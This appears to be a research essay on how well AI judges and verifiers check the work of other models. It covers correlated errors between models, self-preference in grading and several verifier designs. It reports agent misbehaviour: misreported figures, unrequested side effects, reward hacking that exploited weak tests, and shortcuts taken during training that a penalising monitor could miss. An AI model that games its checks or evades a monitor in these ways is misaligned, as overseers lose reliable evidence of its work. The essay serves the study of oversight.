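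But programs with the same mistake don't always fail together. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when arithmetic has limited precision. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more programs fail on the same input only eight times. Other programs failed together because of faults that looked unrelated. Comparing the programs' bugs therefore doesn't show how often the programs fail together.

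Advocates of N-version programming disputed the result for years. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several former students argued that the programmers had worked too casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

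In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study hadn't tested independence because it had counted identical faults rather than coincident failures. They also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics had taken part and which also rejected independence. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, which another critic, Michael Lyu, later wrote with Cai and Vouk, still called fault correlation a debatable topic.

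Knight and Leveson concluded that their programs did not fail independently. Part of the dispute was about a claim they had not made, that voting was useless. On average, one program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and a majority vote among three failed on about 40. Voting therefore removed roughly 94% of the failures, but only about one would have remained if the programs had failed independently.

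### The arithmetic for two checkers

Suppose that two judges each miss 10% of faults, and a fault gets through only if both miss it. The share that gets through is

Pr(both miss) = Pr(first misses) × Pr(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two judges each miss 10% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of faults. If the second judge instead misses 60% of the faults the first missed, both will miss 6%. The table shows both cases for 1,000 faults.

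| | Independent | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| First judge misses | 100 | 100 |
| Second judge misses | 100 | 100 |
| Both miss | 10 | 60 |
| Both give the same verdict | 820 | 920 |

Each judge's own record is identical in the two columns, so measuring the judges one at a time can't distinguish the two cases. A second judge with a better record can even let more faults through. If the first judge misses 10% of faults, a second judge that misses only 8% adds little when the first misses all of those too, because 8% still get through. A second judge that misses 20% of faults, independently of the first, would let only 2% through.

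Agreement between the judges is also misleading, because they agree more often in the column where more faults go undetected. Engineers had proposed testing safety-critical software by running two versions and assuming that matching outputs were correct. On the Airbus A310, a persistent difference between two programs made the slat and flap control system disconnect, and the crew relied on backup procedures. Comparing outputs catches a fault when only one program fails, but not when both make the same error.

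Two judges can miss the same faults even if they have nothing in common. Suppose that 20% of faults are hard to spot, and each judge misses half of the hard ones and none of the easy ones, or 10% of all faults. If their misses are independent on the hard faults, both miss a quarter of those, or 5% of all faults. That is five times the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all faults. Knight and Leveson considered this explanation for their own result, and it fits the students' questionnaire answers, which named similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Replacing one judge with an unrelated one of similar ability would not remove this kind of overlap.

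In the customer migration example, the judge accepts six wrong migrations in every hundred. Also requiring approval from a second judge with the same error rates would reduce this to 1.8 if the judges' errors were independent, or to 3.6 if the second judge accepted 60% of the wrong migrations that the first had accepted. The two judges would also reject more of the 80 correct migrations, about 15 instead of eight if their false rejections were independent.

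### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models make the same mistake. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. It also uses 20 models' ratings of how well résumés matched job descriptions, in 1,800 pairings.

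When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so we should expect more agreement than random choice would give.

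This 60% is not the 60% in the two-judge example. It is the share of *joint* errors that match, and it doesn't tell us how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. For a judge that answers the question itself and accepts only matching answers, we need both numbers:

Pr(judge accepts wrong answer) = Pr(judge is also wrong) × Pr(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong)

A judge can check a worker by answering each question itself and accepting the worker's answer if the two match. If the judge also fails half of the questions the worker failed, and gives the same wrong answer as the worker on 60% of those, it accepts 30% of the worker's wrong answers.

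Kim and colleagues simulated judges of this kind. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

Two models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but on Helm the difference was only about two percentage points after adjusting for accuracy. On the Hugging Face questions it was about seven points, and sharing a base architecture added about eight. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had about 13 points higher agreement when both were wrong.

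### Similarity and rising capability

In the same year, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will usually agree simply because both are right. The measure, called CAPA, compares their agreement with what two independent models of the same accuracy would show:

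κₚ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement. Suppose two models are each right on 80% of questions with four options. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so expected agreement is 65.3%. If the two models actually agree on 80% of questions, κₚ is about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models can differ even if their top choices are the same.

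Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Part of this is legitimate, because similar models may also be more accurate, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, every judge still showed a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model had scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

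They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The models' mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. If this trend continues, a stronger judge could make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them with a stronger worker. The overlap might offset some of the gain in accuracy, although a judge with a low enough error rate would still catch more faults overall.

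Strong models may instead make similar mistakes because they get only hard questions wrong. Goel and colleagues found only a slight rise in similarity on harder questions, which counts against this explanation. Errors in the answer key could also contribute. If two strong models both give the right answer and the key is wrong, they appear to have made the same mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of the errors of accurate models.

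### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Multiple-choice questions are very different from agents' work. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents Knight and Leveson's original specification. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently (z = 29.2). Most of the faulty programs mishandled two conditions that depend on the smallest circle containing three points. Many computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is too large when the triangle they form has an obtuse angle.

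Using a different vendor's agent helped only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system. The figure was also 55% for pairs written in different programming languages.

Majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues present this as strong evidence for using several agents. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average would have been about 173 failures before voting. Voting eliminated all failures in 68% of the groups of three, but when two programs in a group shared the circle mistake, the vote usually failed on the same 419 inputs as they did.

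In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a more varied set of problems. They had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They discarded solutions that failed basic tests, then measured the improvement from majority voting as a share of the improvement predicted if solutions failed independently.

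| Group of five solutions | Share of predicted improvement achieved |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% |
| All from the same prompt style | 42% |
| From at least two prompt styles | 44% |

Mixing models nearly doubled the share, but mixing prompts barely changed it, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size, than on ordinary inputs. Edge cases are often where a developer would most want a second check.

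The single-model groups were still right more often overall, 94% of the time compared with 91% for mixed groups. Strong models had more solutions left after the basic tests, so they probably account for more of the single-model groups. A developer with one strong model and several weak ones may do better by using the strong model twice than by adding a weak one for variety.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models had more distinctive failures. This seems to contradict Kim and Goel, but the two studies used different measures. Kim and Goel compared chosen answers, while Nogueira and colleagues counted how many standard deviations the overlap in failed tests was above chance. On a problem with ten tests, two solutions that fail exactly the same tests score 3. If a strong model fails one test and a weak model fails five, including that one, they score only 1, even though the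 weak model offers no protection against the strong one's failure. Low scores between strong and weak models may partly reflect this difference in the number of failures, so the result is weak evidence that models' errors become more different as the models improve.

### Preference for a model's own output

A judge is biased towards its own work if it gives that work a higher mark than equally good work from another source. A judge that misses a fault because it would have made the same mistake doesn't necessarily have this bias. Goel and colleagues credit two 2024 papers, one by Panickssery and colleagues and one by Liu and colleagues, with showing that language models favour their own outputs.

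When a judge makes the same errors as the model it is judging, it can appear to favour that model. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the judge only compared answers with its own, regardless of who wrote them, yet it still overrated models from the same company. A test of favouritism therefore has to compare outputs of equal quality. The evidence of favouritism so far varies by model, as the earlier comparison of 20 models found.

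The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round with six models, Hong (2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*) found that none met the group's standard for employees and that models preferred their own output to better human work.

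Favouritism could explain this, but the models may also have failed to recognise what made the human work better. If a model overlooks a weakness when it writes a report, it may overlook the same weakness when it compares that report with another. Asking each model to compare the human work with a different model's output would help separate the two explanations. Either way, a model is a poor judge of whether its own work is good enough to replace a person's.

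In another recent evaluation, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems each and used one of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, to check the resulting papers, according to Inc. Russia. GPT-6 Astra's own papers did best, with 11 of 15 free of integrity violations, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, four for Claude Opus 5.5 and none for the other six systems.

Scientists agreed with the judge about the direction of the research in every case, but about its scientific quality in only around two-thirds. GPT-6 Astra may simply have been the best system. The researchers could test whether it also favoured itself by having another company's model judge the same papers, and by checking whether human experts disagreed with GPT-6 Astra more often about its own work.

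### Which remedies have support

The software company GitLab recommends reviewing an agent's work with a separate model, or at least in a separate session without access to that agent's reasoning. It gives no measurements, and the evidence is stronger for some parts of this advice than for others.

The evidence that checking in a fresh session helps is weak. A fresh session removes what the model wrote earlier, but the model keeps what it learned in training. In Song's experiment, a review in a fresh session was not significantly better than a single review in the original session. Nogueira and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they grouped solutions from separate attempts by the same model, voting among them achieved only about a quarter of the improvement possible if the attempts had been independent.

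The case for using a different vendor's model as the checker is stronger, though the benefit is partial. Mixing models raised that share from about a quarter to under a half, and changing the agent system reduced exact matches between faulty programs from 65% to 55%. These studies compared models as authors, not as judges. A model may notice a mistake in somebody else's code that it would make in its own, so judges' mistakes could overlap less or more than authors' mistakes do.

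Some pairs of models overlap much less in their mistakes than others, so it makes sense to measure the overlap before choosing a pair. This requires a large set of known faults that both judges have examined. If the first judge misses 10% of faults, it takes about 1,000 known faults to collect 100 of its misses. Even with 100 misses, a measured overlap of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. A developer with only 50 known faults would have about five misses, far too few to measure the overlap.

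Hiding the worker's reasoning, as Anthropic's team preferred to do, can also hide useful evidence in the trajectory, such as error messages. A developer might avoid this by passing on the tool results without the worker's comments. Song's fresh reviewer couldn't see the worker's reasoning either, so that weak result came from using both remedies together.

Giving the second checker different evidence is the best-supported approach. Official test results helped most of the code reviewers in the study by Guo and colleagues, and access to the environment helped GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in AJ-Bench.

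New evidence is less useful if it depends on the worker's understanding of the task, because a test, for example, can repeat the worker's wrong assumption. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that people who design tests are likely to make the same errors as the programmers. A judge can avoid copying the worker's interpretation by deriving its tests from the original request before it reads the worker's code or tests, though it may still reach the same interpretation on its own.

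## Verifiers that must show their evidence

Three judge designs published in 2026 set their main criteria from the original request, before the judge sees the worker's output, and a fourth learns when to gather more evidence. Their developers call them verifiers. The designs ask the judge to cite evidence, and they also control what evidence it collects and how that evidence leads to a verdict. Asking for evidence is not enough on its own, since the evidence checklist that Brown and colleagues tested barely reduced the influence of a false expert note.

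### Matching criteria to screenshots

Researchers at Microsoft and the browser-automation company Browserbase built the Universal Verifier to judge agents that operate websites. As Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, explain, such a run can leave dozens of screenshots, and the decisive evidence may be in only one of them. The verifier works in four main steps:

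1. A model writes a rubric, a list of criteria worth points, from the task alone.
2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the few most relevant ones for each.
3. The verifier scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's own account and then with the screenshots. If the two conflict, the screenshots count.
4. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody would think to put in a rubric. One agent, asked only to compare shipping costs for a car part, also put the part in the shopping cart.

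In another run, an agent had to report how well an image-captioning model performed. It opened the research paper, whose abstract reported a 2.8% improvement on a measure called CIDEr, but told the user the improvement was 6.2%. The verifier compared the answer with the screenshot of the abstract and found the error, which a person could easily have missed.

The verifier reports a process score and an outcome. The process score is the share of available points the agent earned, counting only criteria that apply. The outcome is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product but can't get past a login page may have a perfect process score and a failed outcome. Developers can use the process score to judge whether the agent is at fault, but a user deciding whether to accept the result needs the outcome.

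Early rubrics caused many errors. One task was to find a live music event and songs by the artists, but the rubric also required ticket information and links. Other rubrics penalised the same mistake twice. In the final version, an agent that wrongly picks "Timberlake" as the longest surname in two boy bands loses points for that mistake but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth. Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the verifier's improvement to better rubrics.

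They compared it with two earlier verifiers on 140 runs labelled at Microsoft and 106 labelled by annotators working for Browserbase. WebVoyager's verifier gives one model all the screenshots, up to a limit. WebJudge picks the screenshots most relevant to the task as a whole. The table shows false acceptance and false rejection rates for the outcome.

| Verifier and model | Microsoft, false acceptance | Microsoft, false rejection | Browserbase, false acceptance | Browserbase, false rejection |
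|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

With a newer model, the earlier verifiers accepted far fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones. The Universal Verifier has the lowest false acceptance rate on both sets, though it rejects nearly a third of successful runs. The Browserbase figures are a better guide to new tasks, because the verifier's designer tuned it on the Microsoft runs.

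Even an 8% false acceptance rate can be a problem when the worker fails most of its runs. The published figures imply that about 16 of the 106 Browserbase runs succeeded. The verifier approved about 18 runs, and about seven of those had failed.

Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. They measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. The verifier's kappa with the Browserbase labels was 0.58, and the annotators' kappa with one another ranged from 0.53 to 0.57.

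But the annotators judged each run twice, before and after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasons. Against their first judgements, the verifier's κ was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they considered successful. Against their second, κ was 0.63 and it rejected 35%. The annotators changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure.

Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters, which impressed an annotator, but a cheaper car was still visible in the results. In other cases the annotators may have deferred to a detailed verdict. Showing them some deliberately wrong verdicts would help distinguish corrections from deference.

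The verifier's strictness also affects the scores it gives agents. On Online-Mind2Web's web tasks, the benchmark's own verifier passed 62% of a GPT-5 agent's runs, while the Universal Verifier passed 49%. Correcting the 49% with the error rates from the Browserbase set, which comes from the same benchmark but a different agent, gives about 67%. The lower score therefore doesn't show that the benchmark's own verifier overstated the agent's success rate.

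A typical run with 47 screenshots takes 65 model calls. An expert spent three weeks and ran 32 experiments to develop the design. An AI agent that knew the principles but had none of the prompts took roughly a day to reach about 70% of the expert's agreement with human labels. It mostly made small adjustments and missed the structural changes that had helped the expert most.

### Deciding when to look further

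Screenshots can't always confirm an agent's work, because the agent may claim to have changed a setting without ever displaying the result. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small judge model with a probe, a second model that operates the live application after the worker has finished. The judge lists a few conditions for success and marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. If none is violated but some are unresolved, it can send the probe to investigate up to twice.

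Whether a probe reaches an answer can depend on which check the judge chooses. In one task, every slide of a presentation needed speaker notes. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, had the probe compare all the slides, and the probe kept scrolling without reaching an answer. VeriCUA's judge had it look for a slide without notes, and one such slide was enough to fail the work.

The judge learned this by reinforcement learning, in which training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. A correct verdict earned 1 point without the probe and 0.7 with it. A wrong verdict cost 0.7 points without the probe and 0.3 with it, and failing to reach a verdict cost 1 point. Suppose the judge would be right with probability *p* from the screenshots alone and *q* after probing. Probing then gives a higher expected score when

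*q* > 1.7*p* − 0.4

At *p* = 0.7, the probe is worth using only if it raises the judge's accuracy to at least 79%. Above *p* ≈ 0.82, even a perfect probe isn't worth using. Skipping the probe may be sensible when a judge has to score thousands of training runs, but a judge that approves payments should probably investigate further.

The trained judge averaged 74.1% agreement with the true outcome across desktop, mobile and web tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged 68.7% with the same probes and two worked examples. The closest comparison is the same small model without training, which averaged 69.6%. Most of the trained judge's advantage over GPT-5.4 came from the mobile tasks (77.5% against 66.3%), and the two scored almost the same on desktop tasks.

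The probe used 48% to 60% fewer tokens with VeriCUA than with GPT-5.4, not counting the judge's own tokens. Removing the probe cut VeriCUA's agreement on desktop tasks from 82% to 74%, so it still needed live evidence after training.

### From a claim to a certificate

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, let the judge run experiments on the finished work. The original judge agent in DevAI could only read files. Their system turns a worker's run into a certificate with four parts:

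- *Claims* are statements that the worker's result depends on, including a final claim that the task is done.
- *Obligations* are conditions that must hold for a claim to be true.
- *Evidence* is the result of a check on each obligation, stored so that somebody can repeat it.
- The *verdict* ranges from "verified" through three weaker grades to "refuted".

Separate model calls propose the checks, run them and review the results. The call that writes the obligations for the final claim receives only the task and information about the starting state, so a worker can't reduce the goal to passing the tests it was given. A fixed program, not a model, computes the verdict from the evidence, and a check that crashes never counts in the worker's favour.

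One task was to write a fast function that finds an eigenvector of a matrix *A*, meaning a vector *v* that *A* only scales by some number *λ*, so that *Av* = *λv*. The function had to return the *v* and *λ* for which *λ* is largest in absolute value, for matrices of up to ten rows and columns. For a two-by-two matrix with first row (*a*, *b*), the worker used the formula *v* = (*b*, *λ* − *a*).

The claim was that the function met the task's requirements, and one obligation was that *Av* = *λv*, allowing for small rounding errors. The checking agent tried 4,083 matrices and found one that broke the formula. Both numbers in its first row were about −5.4 × 10²³, and its second row held −0.53 and 0.93. At that size, the computer rounded *λ* to exactly *a*, so *λ* − *a* became zero and the function returned *v* = (−1, 0). The second entry was then 0.53 in *Av* but 0 in *λv*.

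A separate calculation confirmed that *λ* was right, and another formula gave a valid eigenvector for the same matrix, so the fault was in the worker's function. The verdict was "refuted", and the certificate included the matrix so that anyone could repeat the test.

The benchmark had given this function full marks. The benchmark's correctness tests used a single random matrix of each size, and its speed test discarded the answers. Sun and colleagues call the solution reward hacking, meaning it exploits a weakness in the scoring. It could also be an ordinary numerical bug, but the worker's own stress test had shown a similar failure, and the worker left the formula in.

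Sun and colleagues tested the verifier more broadly on 445 recorded runs, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The verifier had to pick a successful run for each task. Its choice could affect the result for only 36 tasks, because in the others all five runs had passed or all five had failed. It picked a successful run for 30 of the 36. A text-only verifier using the same model did so for 24, and the best published setup of that text-only verifier, which used a different model, did so for about 28.

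The scoring may overstate the new system's performance. It gave credit if any of the runs tied for the top rank had passed, and a verifier with only a few grades produces ties more easily than one with fine-grained scores. A user would still have to choose between the tied runs.

The six failures had three causes:

- In two tasks, the verifier approved a wrong result because it used files that the worker had produced as the standard of correctness.
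- In two others, it rejected the only successful run by reading an instruction too literally. One program imported a standard Python module, `sys`, that the task hadn't listed.
- In the last two, the decisive checks couldn't run in the verifier's environment.

In a follow-up test, a stronger model corrected some of the verifier's errors but still approved the same kind of circular evidence and rejected the same import. A certificate can therefore rest on the wrong standard even when every check in it ran properly, but it lets a reader find the mistake, which a bare score does not.

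Producing a run takes about three minutes and costs two cents, while certifying it takes tens of minutes. With the verifier attached, a working agent succeeded at 73 of 87 command-line tasks, up from 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks, up from 37. But it took about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not test how it would do with the same extra time and no verifier.

### Writing the check in advance

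Writing a check once and using it for every attempt at a task would save work. In *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a checking program for each task before any worker has tried it. The agent sees the task and the starting files, but no solution. It also receives a list of the evidence the program will have, nine rules for writing good checks and, for some tasks, a library of 19,603 domain rules.

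A good checking program can test a result without knowing the answer. In one science task, the worker had to write software that locates damage in a metal plate from sound signals. The starting files included a placeholder that always returned the centre of the plate. The plain version of the same agent wrote a program that checked only whether the answer was a point on the plate, so it approved the placeholder. The Veritas program simulated damage at three known points and required an answer within three centimetres of each, and the placeholder failed at the first.

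Zhang and colleagues compared Veritas with seven general-purpose agents, all using the model GLM-5.2. They used κ to measure how well each agent's programs agreed with the benchmarks' official verdicts, and counted a missing verdict as an error. Veritas had the highest κ on all four benchmarks that check a worker's results. It scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks, where the next-best agent scored 0.73, and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, where the next-best scored 0.39.

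These leads are small. Two runs of the same setup differed by up to 0.08, as much as the largest lead. With the model GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own Codex agent beat Veritas on all three benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues could compare them. Writing a program for a customer-service task took about 1.7 million input tokens (most of them cached), slightly fewer than the plain agent used.

### Too strict or too lenient

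Veritas's programs err mostly by rejecting correct work. On Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are known to be correct. They rejected 97% of attempts in which the worker had done nothing and 89% of attempts with missing steps or damaged files.

If a program with these error rates checked the hundred customer migrations from earlier, it would accept 36 of the 80 correct ones and about two of the 20 wrong ones. About 6% of the accepted work would be wrong, compared with 7.7% for the judge. But the program would reject 44 correct migrations, compared with the judge's eight. The rates on real work may differ, because Zhang and colleagues constructed the test attempts.

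Adding checks can make a verifier worse. When Zhang and colleagues removed the nine writing rules but kept the rest of the system, the agent wrote more checks and rejected more correct work, and κ on the customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25. The Universal Verifier's early rubrics had the same fault.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, reports a similar limit for an agent that graded whole software projects. Three revisions of its instructions added, among other things, directions to test the complete program and to stop repairing the worker's bugs before grading. These revisions raised the share of tasks on which the agent picked the best version from 58% to 67%. A fourth, which added long lists of rules, cut the share to 60%.

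Checking programs can also be too lenient, because they test only what their author thought to require. Zhang and colleagues found many such gaps when they audited official checks. One program for a data-loading task compared five totals but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer", much as the row count in the migration example passes when customers are missing.

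Such gaps were common in DeepSWE, a set of coding tasks, where the official checks for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with a piece of the code missing. Agent-as-a-Verifier may do better because it can search for a counterexample after seeing the work, but it too searches only for violations of conditions that a model wrote down.

### When workers train against the verifier

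A gap in a check becomes more serious if developers use the check to train the worker, because reinforcement learning rewards whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong work.

The Qwen team observed this while training a model on programming tasks with tests as the reward. Some runs passed by taking shortcuts, such as finding the original fix online. In an earlier analysis, only 4% of runs had retrieved a solution this way, but 72% of those runs passed, compared with 60% of all runs. Late in training, the pass rate stayed high while the share of runs that passed without shortcuts fell sharply.

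The team then trained the model with a monitor that read each trajectory and reduced the reward for suspected shortcuts. After each stretch of training, an agent reviewed recent runs and added new kinds of shortcut to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
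| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the first model. A run with a detected shortcut may still produce working code, but it is poor evidence that the model could have solved the task by itself.

A lenient verifier also did harm in a more controlled experiment. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to name the features behind a decision. With an exact verifier, the model's true score on new cases rose from 0.73 to 0.87. With a verifier that did not penalise extra features, the model listed more and more of them, and the verifier's score reached 0.97 while the true score ended at 0.69.

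The kind of error matters more than the overall error rate, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such training. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the worker can learn to trigger may stop or reverse its progress. The review also cites a verifier whose false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it checked became stronger, so the error rate measured on one worker may be far below the rate on its successor.

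VeriCUA performed reasonably well in a short training test. The share of tasks that a worker solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1% after it was trained against the verifier. During that training, 81.4% of the verifier's verdicts were correct, and its false rejection rate was only 4.6%. Most of its errors must therefore have been approvals of failed runs, which the worker might learn to exploit with longer training.

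*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed verifier stays effective as workers improve, so developers have to keep updating their verifiers. The monitor's results support this, but the monitor that penalised shortcuts during training also counted them afterwards. A worker could therefore lower the count by finding shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. A check not used in training would give a more reliable count.

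Developers also need to know when a verifier has become worse, and *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) warns that measuring the share of all failures it catches can mislead them. Suppose a verifier checks only whether a migration has lost any customers. At first, most failed migrations have this fault, and the verifier catches them. The worker then learns through training not to lose customers, and the failures that remain involve wrong addresses. The verifier now catches almost none of the failures, although it detects missing customers as well as before. Developers should test it on cases labelled for missing customers and add another check for the addresses, rather than retrain it because of the lower score.

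## Predicting what a code change affects inside one codebase

Coding agents regularly break features that nobody asked them to touch. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* tested ten models on chains of 20 successive requests and measured the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest share (23%) and Kimi K3 the highest (43%), with GPT-6 Astra at 35%. If every request carried the same risk, the chance of a regression would be about 1% to 3% per request. The broken test usually covered something the same agent had built earlier.

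A verifier that takes its criteria from the latest request won't check for this damage, because the request doesn't mention the features at risk. Somebody first has to work out which features to check. This is easiest within a single codebase, where a tool can read all the code and researchers can compare its predictions with what developers actually changed.

### Seed changes and impacted entities

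*A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2025) gives an example from a Java program. A developer changed the type of a counter, `loadCounter`, from `int`, a plain whole number, to `AtomicInteger`, an object that several parts of a program can safely update at once. Unlike an `int`, an `AtomicInteger` has to be created before the program can use it, so the developer also had to add a line to the constructor, the code that sets up a new object.

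The change to the counter is the *seed change*, the one that triggers the others. The constructor is an *impacted entity*, a named piece of code that has to change only because of the seed. Entities can be classes, methods or fields (the variables that belong to a class).

Here the Java compiler would have caught a constructor the developer forgot to update, because the new counter is `final` and a class that leaves a `final` field unset doesn't compile. Other impacts cause no error message. If a method starts sorting its results differently, code that relied on the old order still compiles and runs but may give wrong answers.

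### Ways of finding impacted code

One approach is to follow a dependency graph. If method `c` calls `a`, and `a` calls `b`, a tool that starts from a change in `a` lists `b` and `c`. It can then add the methods that call those two or are called by them, but the list soon becomes very long.

A tool can also search the project's history for code that developers have often changed together, on the assumption that they will need to change it together again. This can find connections that don't appear as calls in the code, such as two copies of the same logic. But developers often put unrelated changes into one commit (a recorded set of changes). For example, three files in the Java tool Apache Ivy had changed together in eight earlier commits, but only one of those commits changed no other files, and the others changed up to 282 files.

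A third method is to run the program, usually through its tests, and record what happens. *Change Impact Recommendation for JavaScript* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026) describes a function that emits an event. A listener for that event sets a timer that later starts a third function. The first function never calls the other two by name, so a tool that only reads the code may miss the connection, while a recording shows it. However, a recording can't show dependencies in code that the tests never run.

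History and recordings find largely different functions. *Caprese* (Tavakoli and Alimadadi, 2026) combined the two to recommend functions for inspection after 100 sets of changes to JavaScript programs. Of the relevant functions in the top 60 recommendations, 23% were found by both methods, 43% by recordings alone, and 35% by history alone.

Finally, a developer can ask a language model what a change will affect. *From Seed to Scope* (Yadavally and Nguyen, 2026) compared its own model-based system, RIPPLE, with earlier techniques on 100 bug fixes from Java projects. Each technique started from one changed method and tried to name the other methods that the developers had changed in the same commit.

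| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History of joint changes | 4.9% | 17.1% | 5.2% |
| Dependency graph | 7.6% | 64.7% | 11.1% |
| Similar wording | 11.9% | 25.2% | 13.1% |
| ATHENA (graph and a small language model) | 18.0% | 31.2% | 17.9% |
| RIPPLE with GPT-4o | 28.2% | 36.3% | 25.0% |

Here, low precision means that many entries on the list are wrong, and low recall means that many changed methods are missing from it. The researchers calculated F1 for each commit and then averaged it, so it is lower than the average precision and recall would suggest. The dependency graph found nearly two-thirds of the impacted methods, but listed roughly a dozen wrong ones for each right one. History did worst overall, yet in 21% of the commits it found an impacted method that the graph missed.

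RIPPLE first collects the methods changed in the last 100 commits that touched the seed's file, then adds the methods they call and the other methods in their classes. This rules out 86% of a project's methods on average and keeps 77% of the impacted ones. A language model then reads the bug report and the seed method and writes a plan of the necessary changes. Using this plan, a model picks methods from the remaining candidates several times, and RIPPLE keeps only the methods the model picks every time. Keeping every method the model picks at least once raises recall to 51% but cuts precision to 18%.

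In 31 of the 100 commits, RIPPLE didn't find any of the impacted methods. About half of these failures involved similar edits in places that don't depend on one another. In one fix to Ivy, developers removed the same kind of cleanup code from two classes. RIPPLE's plan included checking similar code elsewhere, but its final step missed some of it.

### GPT-5 without a copy of the code

Stengg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict what a change affects without a graph or a history search. They gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini 40 commits from 14 Java projects. For each commit, each model received the names of the seed changes and a link to the pre-commit code on GitHub, and had to name every other entity that would need to change. Two of the researchers had worked out the correct answers by hand.

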